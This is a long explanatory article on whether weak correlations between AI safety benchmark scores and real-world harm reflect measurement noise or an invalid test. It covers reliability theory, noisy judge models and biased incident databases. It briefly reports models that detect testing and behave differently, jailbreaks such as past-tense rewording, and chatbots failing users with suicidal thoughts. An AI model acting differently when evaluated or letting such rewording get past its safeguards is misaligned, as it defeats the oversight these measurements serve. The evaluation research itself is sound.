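# Weak correlation between AI benchmark scores and deployment risk: measurement error or a broken link?

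## What can a weak correlation between a benchmark and deployment risk mean?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring an AI model's responses. Developers and governments use these benchmarks to judge how much harm a model might do once released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that highly consequential decisions about releasing models rest partly on them. This makes sense only if models that do badly on a benchmark also tend to do more harm after release. A weak correlation between scores and later harm could mean that the measurements were too noisy to show a real connection, or that there is no connection and the benchmark is no guide to risk.

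### Twenty models and a correlation of 0.25

Suppose twenty language models come out in the same year. Before release, a testing institute gives each model the same 500 prompts, and a grading program marks every reply as safe or unsafe. A model's benchmark score is its percentage of unsafe replies, and the scores range from 4 to 22. In the three months after release, reviewers screen a random sample of 100,000 conversations with each model and count the harmful events, such as a user obtaining instructions for poisoning a neighbour or a model talking a patient out of taking his medicine. The counts range from 2 to 19, with an average of 9. The correlation between scores and counts is 0.25.

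The institute wants to know each model's deployment risk, the expected harm from the model in real use. This risk depends on how often harmful events occur and how severe they are. Nobody can observe expected harm directly, so the institute uses the number of harmful events as its outcome measure, which is whatever a study records to stand for deployment risk. This measure is crude because it ignores severity. A model with nine trivial events gets the same count as a model with eight trivial events and a death.

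A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures follow a straight line. To compute it, we subtract the average score from each model's score and divide by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. We do the same with the event counts, multiply the two results for each model, and average the twenty products. If models with above-average scores mostly have above-average counts, most of the products are positive and the correlation is high. A correlation of 1 means the count can be calculated exactly from the score, while 0 means a straight-line prediction from the score is no better than guessing the average count.

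The institute's correlation of 0.25 is much closer to useless. Its square is 0.06, so a straight-line prediction from the benchmark accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the counts. If we picked two such models at random and guessed that the one with the worse score would cause more harmful events, we would be right about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. This assumes that the scores and the counts both follow a bell curve.

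### True scores and random error

Tests of people raise the same difficulty, and psychologists have a developed theory of it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that the theory carries over, because a benchmark is a measuring instrument much like an intelligence test, with models as the test takers. They have in mind benchmarks for prediction tasks such as image classification, but the basic model is general enough for safety tests too. It splits every result in two:

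observed score = true score + random error

The true score is the average that a measure would give over endless repetitions under the same conditions. Random error, or noise, is the difference between a single result and that average. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt may get a safe reply in one run and an unsafe reply in the next. These differences average out over many runs. The outcome measure is also noisy, because a different sample of 100,000 conversations with the same model would have contained a somewhat different number of harmful events.

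The usual assumptions are that random errors average zero and that they correlate neither with the true scores nor with one another. It then follows that the variances add up (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). The spread of the observed scores across the twenty models consists of real differences between the models plus noise, and the reliability of a measure is the share that is real:

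reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of random error)

Suppose the benchmark scores have a variance of 25 across models, and repeated runs of a single model have a variance of 4. Real differences between models then account for 21 of the 25, so the reliability of the scores is 0.84. For rare events that occur independently, a count that averages 9 has a variance of about 9 from chance alone. If the event counts have a variance of 18 across models, half of that is chance, so their reliability is only 0.5.

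A reliability figure depends on which models are tested and what counts as a repetition. If the institute had tested twenty near-copies of one model, whose true scores had a variance of 4 instead of 21, the same benchmark with the same noise would have had a reliability of only 0.5. If the institute reruns its 500 prompts, the random error comes only from chance variation in the replies and the grading. If it draws 500 fresh prompts from the same source, the choice of prompts adds to that error and the reliability falls.

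According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a benchmark score supports a conclusion about expected performance on new items of the same kind if three conditions hold: the test items are independent of the model (its developers did not train it on them, for example), they are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. None of these conditions concerns harm, so a conclusion about deployment risk needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask researchers to state such assumptions, collect evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

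### Four explanations

How, then, could the institute have ended up with 0.25?

A weak correlation can mean that either measure contains random error. This error blurs the ranking of the models and pulls the correlation towards zero, multiplying it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, about 0.65 here. The true correlation is the correlation between the two measures' true scores, which contain no random error.

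The instruments may also suffer from systematic error, a distortion that remains however often the measurement is repeated. For example, the grading program might mark a refusal as unsafe whenever it quotes the dangerous request. Models that explain their refusals at length would then get bad scores on every run, and the error would become part of their "true" scores, which are stable but can be wrong. On the outcome side, the reviewers' software might catch harmful events only in English, so that a model popular in Brazil looks safer than it is. A distortion that adds the same three points to every model doesn't change the correlation, but one that affects some models more than others can lower or raise it. If the same faulty program graded both the test replies and the real conversations, the same errors would appear in both sets of results and make the benchmark look better than it is.

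The correlation may also be weak because of which models were compared and how they were deployed. There are only twenty models, and if they are treated as a random sample from a larger population, a correlation of 0.25 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.22 to 0.62. The models may be too similar for any test to separate them, or some may run behind filters that stop unsafe replies before a user sees them. The correlation could therefore be low even if the benchmark is sound and the outcome count is accurate.

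Finally, the property that the benchmark measures may have little to do with the harm that occurs. The institute's prompts might be mostly requests for help with weapons, while most of the harm in use comes from bad medical advice to people with no ill intent. A model can reliably refuse the weapons requests and still give bad medical advice. The true correlation would then be weak, and even perfect measurements of a thousand models would show a weak correlation. The link between benchmark and risk is broken when the true correlation is zero, or too small to be useful for the models and uses in question.

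Systematic error shares features with both random error and a broken link. It is a fault in the instrument, so it is a measurement problem in the ordinary sense. But repeating the test does not remove it, and because it is part of the true scores, it can lower the true correlation just as an irrelevant instrument can. Someone who removed all the random error from the institute's data and still found a weak correlation would not know whether the test was biased or irrelevant. The distinction also depends partly on what the institute says the test measures. If the institute advertises it as a measure of safety in general, the missing medical questions are a defect of the test. If it advertises only a measure of willingness to help with weapons, the test may be accurate and its link to harm weak.

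Several of these explanations can be true at once. Suppose the institute tests a property that correlates with harm at 0.60 across all the models it will ever have to judge. The twenty models in the study are more alike than that full set, which lowers the correlation to 0.50. The faulty grading and the English-only screening lower it to 0.39. Random error multiplies this by 0.65, so the institute observes 0.25. Now suppose instead that the models are varied and the instruments have no systematic error, but the property correlates with harm at only 0.39. After the same loss to random error, the institute again observes 0.25. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the twenty pairs of figures alone. Random error explains only part of the weak correlation in both cases, so the choice between "noise or a broken link" becomes a question of how much each cause contributes. Whether a true correlation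 of 0.39 counts as a broken link also depends on the decision it is meant to inform.

Sociologists faced a similar question in the Fragile Families Challenge, where researchers competed to predict how young people's lives would turn out and every model predicted poorly. Some concluded that such outcomes might be unpredictable in principle. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that this conclusion needs more support, because a small sample or missing information about the families could have produced the same result. Likewise, a weak correlation between a benchmark and deployment risk is evidence that the two are unrelated only to the extent that researchers have ruled out such explanations.

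### Models, kinds of misbehaviour, or prompts

So far each data point has been a model, but studies can also correlate test results with behaviour in use across kinds of misbehaviour within one model, or across single prompts. A correlation across models shows whether the model with the worse score does more harm, which matters to a regulator deciding which models to allow. A correlation across kinds of misbehaviour shows whether the faults that are common in the test are also the common ones in use, which a developer needs to know when choosing between working on flattery and working on leaks of private data. A correlation across prompts shows whether failure on a test prompt predicts failure on a similar request from a user, which is useful for building a filter.

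A benchmark that correlates with deployment risk at one level may not do so at another. Suppose two models both flatter the user in 20 per cent of test replies, invent facts in 5 per cent and leak private data in 1 per cent. In use, the first model does these things 40, 10 and 2 times per 100,000 replies, and the second 4, 1 and 0.2 times. Test rates correlate perfectly with rates in use across the three behaviours within each model. But the benchmark doesn't distinguish the two models, because it gives them identical scores even though the first does these things ten times as often in use.

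Pooling different kinds of misbehaviour can hide a benchmark's failure to rank models. A study of twenty models and five kinds of misbehaviour has a hundred data points, one for each pair. If flattery is common and leaks are rare in every model, both on the benchmark and in deployment, the correlation over all hundred points will be high even if the benchmark cannot rank the models. A reported correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether each point is a model or a pairing of a model with a kind of misbehaviour.

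### Why the answer matters

If random error is the main cause, more measurement will help, whether that means more prompts, repeated runs, or a longer or larger sample of real use. In the institute's case, most of the noise is in the event counts, so it needs more data on real use, and further runs of the benchmark would achieve little. If the error is systematic, the faulty measure needs to be fixed. If the models were badly chosen, the study needs to be redone with a better selection. If the property the benchmark measures has little to do with the harm, the institute needs a different test.

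An institute that mistakes measurement error for a broken link will discard a working test. If it instead mistakes a broken link for measurement error, it will spend money on increasingly precise measurements of something irrelevant to deployment risk, and will probably trust the results more because they are precise. The second mistake seems more dangerous when the score helps decide whether a model goes on sale.

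### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the current official statement of the problem. The report, published in February 2026 and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, was guided by over 100 independent experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. This statement is qualitative, and any of the four explanations could make it true.

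Their reasons are more specific, and most of them suggest something other than random error. Rerunning the same benchmark would not fix any of the following problems. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model find the right answer by a shortcut. Some models were trained on the test questions. Models can increasingly detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Testers also cannot foresee every use, and even a trivial change of wording can matter. For example, researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

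Two studies in the *International AI Safety Report* show harm that benchmarks missed. In one, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. This is good evidence that those benchmarks did not cover what the training changed, because noise is unlikely to produce such a large gap in one direction. The other study examined more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting with models that had strong benchmark results, and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous replies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns the level of harm, whereas a correlation concerns the order of the models. A benchmark could rank medical models perfectly by safety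 even if the best of them sometimes gave dangerous advice.

In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, listed similar testing problems, including memorised answers, models that notice they are being tested, and tests that have become too easy. When nearly every model scores close to the maximum, real differences between scores shrink and the remaining noise accounts for more of the variation, which lowers reliability. One response the Panel describes is continuous measurement, which tracks how a system behaves after release through usage data, incident reports and user reports. These records would supply the outcome data for the twenty-model case, most of which is currently missing. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are remain limited for most risks,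 and the Panel adds that developers have no common standard for analysing usage patterns while protecting privacy.

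## How noisy are safety benchmark scores?

Records of harm in real use are scarce, but anyone with the prompts and access to a model can run a benchmark twice and see how much the score changes. The size of the change depends on what the tester varies between runs. An error in anything held fixed repeats in every run, so the same fault can be random error in one design and systematic error in another.

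### A test with 200 items

A benchmark's items are a sample of the requests that users might make. Suppose a tester draws 200 items independently from a large pool, and a model replies safely to 90 per cent of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a score and the average over endless fresh draws, is

standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percentage points. A second draw could easily give 88 or 92 per cent although the model had not changed.

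Whether a standard error of 2.1 points is large depends on how much the models differ. If their true safe-reply rates have a standard deviation of 3 points and each model gets its own random sample of 200 items, the true variance is 9 and the error variance is about 4.5, so the reliability is 9 ÷ 13.5, or 0.67. With the same error variance, the reliability would be 0.89 if the true rates had a standard deviation of 6 points, and 0.18 if they had a standard deviation of 1 point.

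Noise makes it hard to compare the newest models, whose scores tend to be close together. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), AI judges scored dozens of systems on general chat benchmarks. Differences between systems made up 4 to 19 per cent of the variance in single judgments, depending on the benchmark. Among ten current frontier models, the share was only 1.9 to 4.2 per cent on three of the four sets of items.

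More items reduce the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, predicts the reliability of a test that is n times as long, with added items of the same kind:

new reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The present reliability, r, is 0.67. Doubling the test to 400 items raises it to 0.80. Reaching 0.90 takes 900 items and reaching 0.95 takes 1,900, so each gain requires adding more items than the last.

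The formula understates the standard error if the items are not independent. Suppose the 200 items are really 40 templates with five variants each, and a model's results on variants of the same template correlate at 0.5. The test is then only as precise as one with about 67 independent items, and the standard error is 3.7 points.

The choice of items causes random error if the tester draws new ones for each run. Once a developer publishes a fixed set, everybody reruns the same 200 prompts. If the set happens to contain many requests that one model handles badly, that model scores poorly every time, so the error is systematic.

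### Replies and wording

The standard error of 2.1 points includes the chance variation in the model's replies, because each item received only one. Suppose a model always replies safely to 80 per cent of the items in the pool and has a 50 per cent chance of replying safely to each of the rest. Sampling ten replies to each of the 200 items would lower the standard error from 2.1 to 1.5 points. Using 400 items with one reply each would lower it by the same amount, with 400 replies instead of 2,000. More replies to the original 200 items could not bring the error below 1.4 points, because the choice of items would remain a source of error.

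*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For the same budget, asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using more questions and wordings.

Testers often set a model's "temperature" to zero, which switches off the random choice of words. The model then gives more or less the same reply each time, which looks like perfect reliability. But if the released product runs at a higher temperature, that reply may misrepresent what users get. The tester has then replaced a random error with a systematic one that repeating the test won't reveal. Messing also cites a study in which accuracy still varied between runs at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of up to nine points, because of the computing infrastructure.

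The wording of the test prompts is a similar case. Using one wording throughout builds its quirks into every run, whereas sampling several wordings and averaging the results gives a random error that shrinks as wordings are added. The choice affects the ranking only if a wording suits some models better than others, which does happen. In another study that Messing cites, reordering the answer options in MMLU moved models by up to eight places.

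### The judge

Testers mostly use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether open-ended replies are harmful. A judge may give the same reply different scores when called repeatedly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7 per cent of the variance in a judge's scores to differences between repeated calls on the same question. This error is random, and most of it averages out over a long test. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used ten runs of one judge on 200 cases per task. Its confidence intervals were narrow compared with the full spread of model scores, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

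The choice of judge matters more. Messing had three judge models rate 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the MLCommons consortium. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 per cent of the uncertainty in the average score, and disagreements over particular replies for another 16.7 per cent. Variation between the items accounted for 20.8 per cent. In this experiment and one on political ideology, the usual standard error, which leaves out variation between judges and wordings, was 53 to 70 per cent too small. A ranking would be less affected if one judge scored every model and was equally strict with all of them.

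Human judges can disagree about whether an AI's replies are safe. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of AI replies on mental health. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 means identical ratings.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judge models against human labels on replies that are hard to classify. The researchers put 100 requests from HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests, to four models that anyone can download. They used plain prompts and four "jailbreaks", which are methods for getting past a model's safety training. A first judge flagged the replies it classed as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful, and the researchers compared the ratings with the verdicts of four established judges.

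On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The judge that comes with HarmBench correctly classified 45 per cent of one model's replies to plain requests and 58 per cent of another's. Combining judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. When all the other judges were wrong, the remaining one was right in as few as 17 per cent of cases. Adding similar judges will not remove these shared errors, because they are systematic.

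These accuracies cover only replies that the first judge had flagged. The sample therefore lacks most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and any harmful replies that the first judge missed. Human raters judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful, so more than three-quarters of the flags were false alarms. False alarms can also change how jailbreaks rank. One jailbreak tries up to 10,000 variants of a request until a judge flags a reply. On one model it appeared to be the most successful method, but it came last once the researchers allowed for false alarms.

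The researchers also offer a subset of 41 requests on which the judges are more consistent. The judges' average accuracy is 70 per cent on this subset, compared with 57 per cent (according to the paper's text) or 53 per cent (according to a caption) on all the requests. However, the researchers chose the subset by the judges' accuracy on these same replies, so the gain would probably be smaller on new replies. Leaving out the requests that are hard to judge also narrows what the test covers.

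Suppose the judge in the 200-item test mislabels 5 per cent of safe replies and 5 per cent of harmful ones, at random and at the same rates for every model. A true difference of 10 points between two models then shrinks to 9 on average. The errors also add noise, and the reliability falls from 0.67 to 0.55. If the judge mislabels 30 per cent of each, which is 70 per cent accuracy, the difference shrinks to 4 points and the reliability falls to 0.11. Error rates that vary between models also bias the comparison, and a longer test does not remove the bias. If the judge mislabels 5 per cent of one model's safe replies and 10 per cent of another's, two equally safe models will score 4.5 points apart on average.

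### The judge's instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same replies under twelve sets of instructions that shared one definition of harm. The replies came from six models, each of which replied once to all 400 HarmBench requests. The share of replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2 to 5.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. Rephrasing the instructions without changing their structure or the judge's role moved a model's rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. The rate varied by far the most for requests involving copyright and did not change for those involving harassment.

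The rankings were steadier. Zhang compared them using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.89, so switching from one set of instructions to another typically reversed the order of about one of the fifteen pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 ranked worst every time, while GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose scores were close, often swapped places.

Across the six models, Zhang's published rates under the instructions that gave DeepSeek V3 its lowest rate correlate at about 0.94 with those under the instructions that gave it its highest. The correlation is high because the stricter instructions raised most of the rates together. The choice of instructions could therefore determine whether a model stays below a limit of 20 per cent while hardly affecting a correlation. These six models differ widely, though, and the correlation would probably be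 less stable for a group of closely matched models. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which instructions give the right answer.

In Messing's results on AILuminate, the wording of the instructions alone contributed less than 0.5 per cent of the uncertainty, but particular combinations of wording and judge contributed another 12.4 per cent. A phrase may make one judge stricter and another more lenient, so the effect disappears when scores are averaged over judges but remains in full when a benchmark uses only one. This error is systematic with a single judge and fixed instructions, and using several judges and wordings makes part of it random.

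### Faults in the code

Faults in a benchmark's code tend to cause systematic error, because they usually have the same effect each time the code runs. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, examined 31 safety benchmarks from late 2022 to late 2024 and found that only 39 per cent had code that ran without modification. Several of the others failed because a new version of OpenAI's programming library had changed its commands. Two testers repaired these faults independently, one by rewriting the commands and the other by adding code to make the old ones work.

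Chu and colleagues argue that such repairs make results hard to compare, but they did not measure the effect on scores. The problem is worse when each developer repairs the benchmark and publishes its own model's score, because differences between repairs then look like differences between models. No developer would notice this by repeating its own test. If one laboratory tests every model with the same repaired code, any distortion at least comes from a common source.

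Stored answers can also hide noise. In Anand's experiment, a server initially returned exact copies of earlier answers for 99.8 per cent of the repeated calls. The judges appeared perfectly consistent until Anand noticed that the responses had the same identifiers.

### Tests of agents

Testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, adds further sources of error, such as simulated users. Caban divides an agent test into three layers: how well the tasks represent the ability being tested, how closely the simulated users behave like real ones, and how well the grading matches an independent human standard. Each layer gets a validity between 0 and 1, and the product of the three is meant as an upper limit on the validity of the whole test. If the layers lost 30, 20 and 25 per cent of their validity, the limit would be 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.42.

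Caban takes the estimates from other studies. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, so Caban puts the validity of the tasks at 0.62. A comparison of simulated and real users gives 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The analysis has no figure for grading on any of its four benchmarks, so Caban calculates no total for them. Three of the four grade by a fixed rule, such as checking the final state of a database. Such a rule always grades the same result the same way, so it adds no random error, but it can make systematic errors.

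The multiplication assumes that the losses in the three layers are independent. Caban calls the result a conceptual bound and does not claim to have proved it. If the same bad tasks cause the losses in all three layers, as much as 70 per cent could remain instead of 42. The inputs are also of different kinds: a failure rate from airline tasks, a calibration error from retail tasks and a coefficient of agreement. Their product is neither a reliability nor a correlation, and we cannot use it to estimate how much noise weakens the link between an agent benchmark and harm.

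Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 report no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate failings, so the share in the whole field may be lower. The correction matters for safety tests because most replies are safe. On AILuminate about 94 per cent are, so a judge that called every reply safe would be right about 94 per cent of the time without detecting a single unsafe one.

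### Differences between models

When developers publish a measure of uncertainty, it is usually a standard error for each model's score. Someone choosing between two models needs the standard error of the difference, which also depends on how the errors in the two scores are correlated. If the errors in the 200-item test are uncorrelated, the difference between two models has a standard error of 3.0 points, so a gap must be at least about 5.9 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level. Two models picked at random from the group would differ by only 3.4 points on average.

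If both models answer the same items, a draw with many difficult requests lowers both scores, and this part of the error cancels out of the difference between them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.1 points. The reliability of the scores across models rises from 0.67 to 0.80, the same gain as from doubling the number of items. An outsider needs the results for each item to calculate this.

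The judge can have the opposite effect. Suppose again that each run draws its own items, but the judge is too strict with some models and too lenient with others, by amounts with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If a different judge scored each run, the reliability would be 0.57, and even an unlimited number of items could not raise it above 0.80. But a tester who reran the benchmark with the same judge would estimate the reliability at 0.71, which is higher than the 0.67 for a judge without this fault. The estimate rises because the judge makes the same errors in every run, so they look like real differences between models.

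Anand estimated this ceiling for benchmarks of general answer quality. With a single judge, the reliability of MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, could be at most 0.60 if the judge came from the full panel of nine, or 0.80 if it came from the six current models among them. With thirty items and one judge, the smallest detectable difference was between 0.58 and 1.24 points on a five-point scale, depending on the benchmark. The median of 60 improvements Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points. Having the judge compare two answers side by side raised the ceiling to 0.99, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. These numbers may differ for safety benchmarks, which usually measure whether a reply is harmful rather than how good it is.

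Few papers contain enough information to check how noisy their scores are. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than a quarter stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once, and between 46 and 67 per cent reported any uncertainty. If developers published each model's result on each item, as scored by at least two judges, others could estimate the reliability of the differences between models. They need that estimate to correct a correlation for noise.

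## How well is deployment risk itself measured?

A benchmark with almost no noise can still correlate weakly with deployment risk if the outcome measure is poor. Researchers can choose from four main kinds of outcome measure.

| Outcome measure | What it counts | What it divides by | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Harmful events that reached the news or a contributor | Nothing | Private, gradual and unexplained harm |
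| Company enforcement figures | Banned accounts, removed content, reports to authorities | Usually nothing | Whatever the company failed to detect |
| Graded conversations | Replies or conversations that a grader marks as harmful | The number sampled | What people did after the conversation |
| Controlled trials with users | Results in groups with and without the model | The number of participants | Rare or slow harm, and users unlike the participants |

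The institute in the twenty-model example used graded conversations, as OpenAI has done with its own traffic. What this leaves out is clearer from a formula in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, where Srivastava and Sah (2026) split the expected loss from each decision by an AI system into three factors:

expected loss = probability of failure × probability of harm if there is a failure × average severity of the harm

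Graded conversations estimate how often a model gives dangerous replies, but not how often people act on them. Suppose two models each give dangerous medical advice in 10 of every 100,000 replies. Doctors use one and act on 1 in 100 of the dangerous replies, while patients use the other and act on 1 in 5. If the resulting harms are equally severe, the patients' model does twenty times as much harm per reply, yet the graded conversations show no difference. Incident databases, by contrast, record reported harm but not the number of conversations that went well.

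### From event to database entry

Suppose a chatbot persuades a patient to stop taking his blood thinner, and he has a stroke two weeks later. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that such a case must pass before it appears in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, reporting, capture and scope.

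A stroke is easy to detect but harder to attribute to a chatbot, because the doctor may not know that the patient had consulted one, and some people with his condition have strokes anyway. Even if the family suspects the chatbot, he may have deleted the conversation. If there is a record, someone has to pass it to a journalist, a court or a regulator. The report then has to reach the database, which is less likely if it appeared only in a local paper in Portuguese. Finally, the editors have to decide that the case fits their definition of an incident.

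Each filter removes a share of the cases that passed the one before, so the losses multiply. If half the cases passed each of the six filters, 1 in 64 would reach the database. If 60 per cent passed each filter because the chatbot was famous, about 1 in 21 would, and the famous chatbot would have about three times as many entries for the same amount of harm.

The two best-known databases also collect their cases differently. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit news articles and other documents, which human editors review. It held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues described it, and 123 named contributors had made 84 per cent of submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to incidents. It uses language models to classify clusters of articles from a news service. Because it processes the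 news in four-day windows, it may record an article about a lawsuit as a new incident months after the original event.

A few people's interests can shape a volunteer database. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found seven about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. They suspect the number partly reflects the efforts of a small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. In 9.4 per cent of the incidents, neither the developer nor the organisation using the system was known, so these incidents can't be used to compare models.

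Some kinds of harm rarely appear in AI incident databases. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, note that the databases define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that accumulates, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking. People who secretly use AI at work or university also have reason to hide its mistakes. But deepfakes of celebrities are probably overrepresented.

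Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure one harm despite these filters. They wanted to know how many conversations per year involved an American user asking a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them. A program searching the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. It estimated that the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Almost all of these came from two entries that summarised a wider pattern, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three incidents remained after the researchers removed general articles and duplicates.

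Their own estimate was 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. It starts from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and from its figures on how often its models responded badly. Under-reporting accounts for only part of the gap between three incidents and 4 million conversations, because most of the conversations presumably did not end in an injury, and the databases mainly record those that did. The estimate is also rough, because OpenAI's figures on bad responses come from "challenging" conversations and so may overstate the failure rate in ordinary ones.

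The number of conversations in which users sought such support grew faster, from about 4 million to 12 million. On these figures, the share that went badly fell from 60 to 33 per cent while the total harm rose. Someone looking only at the count would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous. The estimate also cannot show which chatbot is the most dangerous, because it applies OpenAI's rates to every company's users. As of May 2026, Google had not published the equivalent figure for Gemini.

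### What 1,331 failures can prove

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, by Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed, or plausibly could have harmed, someone under 18. It is not the direct comparison between benchmark results and harm that its title suggests. Of the incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from a repository called AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Li and colleagues had left the OECD monitor out of their own study because it selects cases with software and defines incidents more broadly.

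Jiao and colleagues had two team members code each incident independently and then settle their disagreements. The coders recorded the harm to the child, the harm to society and the one failure most directly responsible. On a random sample of 150 incidents, their initial agreement was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team therefore treats its findings about failures as provisional.

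They classed 779 of the failures as human, organisational or contextual, 297 as misuse, 196 as technical failures of the model and 59 as failures in handling private data. They conclude that testing models is necessary but cannot by itself anticipate the kinds of harm most often documented for children.

However, the study contains no benchmark scores and does not record which company made each system, so its data cannot be used to test for a correlation with benchmark scores. Some of its cases also fall outside what language-model benchmarks are meant to cover. In one, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him.

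We also cannot tell from the categories whether a test could have predicted the harm. Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues attribute this mainly to a violation of contextual norms rather than a defect in the model, but a tester could have posed as a 13-year-old and asked about the same topics. Likewise, if someone uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a classmate, they may classify the case as malicious use, but many safety benchmarks test whether a generator refuses such requests.

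Even if the benchmark results were known, a collection of incidents would not be enough to judge whether a benchmark predicts risk, because it leaves out the models that had none. Suppose companies release 100 models, of which 90 passed a safety benchmark and 10 failed it. Within a year, 9 of the models that passed and 5 of those that failed cause a serious incident. That is 10 per cent of the models that passed and 50 per cent of those that failed. A researcher who looks only at the 14 models with incidents will find that 9 of them had passed, and may wrongly conclude that the benchmark is worthless.

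Individual cases can still reveal a gap in a type of test. Jiao and colleagues describe a fourteen-year-old who formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then killed himself. They argue that such a relationship can be dangerous even if no single reply breaks a safety rule, so a benchmark that grades replies one at a time could miss the danger. The case is a good reason to test long conversations, but it doesn't show how much of the overall difference in harm between models existing tests miss.

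### Fame and vigilance

Companies see far more of what happens on their systems than journalists do, and some publish how many accounts they ban or how much content they remove. These figures depend on how hard a company looks. They also mix harm that occurred with harm the company prevented, so a high number of bans can indicate either danger or good enforcement.

Differences in detection could reverse a correlation. Suppose three companies' models cause 40, 80 and 120 harmful events per million conversations, and a benchmark predicts these rates exactly. If the companies detect 90, 40 and 20 per cent of their events respectively, they report 36, 32 and 24 events per million. The benchmark then has a correlation of 1 with actual harm and −0.98 with reported harm.

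The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible, since a company that works hard to make its model safe may well also work hard to find the remaining failures. Collecting ten years of reports would not remove the error, which is systematic because it comes from a stable difference between the companies.

Fame has a similar effect on incident databases. Suppose two chatbots are equally dangerous per conversation, but one has ten times as many users and journalists are three times as likely to report any given case involving it. The famous chatbot will have thirty times as many entries. Dividing by the number of conversations removes the effect of use, but the famous chatbot still looks three times as dangerous. This bias makes a benchmark look worse than it is if famous models tend to score well on it, and better if they tend to score badly. Richards and colleagues found large technology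 companies in 35 per cent of the incidents they studied. Without data on use and press coverage, that figure is weak evidence of whether those companies' systems are more harmful than others.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by an AI insurance company, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to adjust such counts for usage. They built an incident index from AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a usage index from user numbers, computing volume and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by roughly 100 per cent a year and the usage index by roughly 350 per cent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80 per cent over the period.

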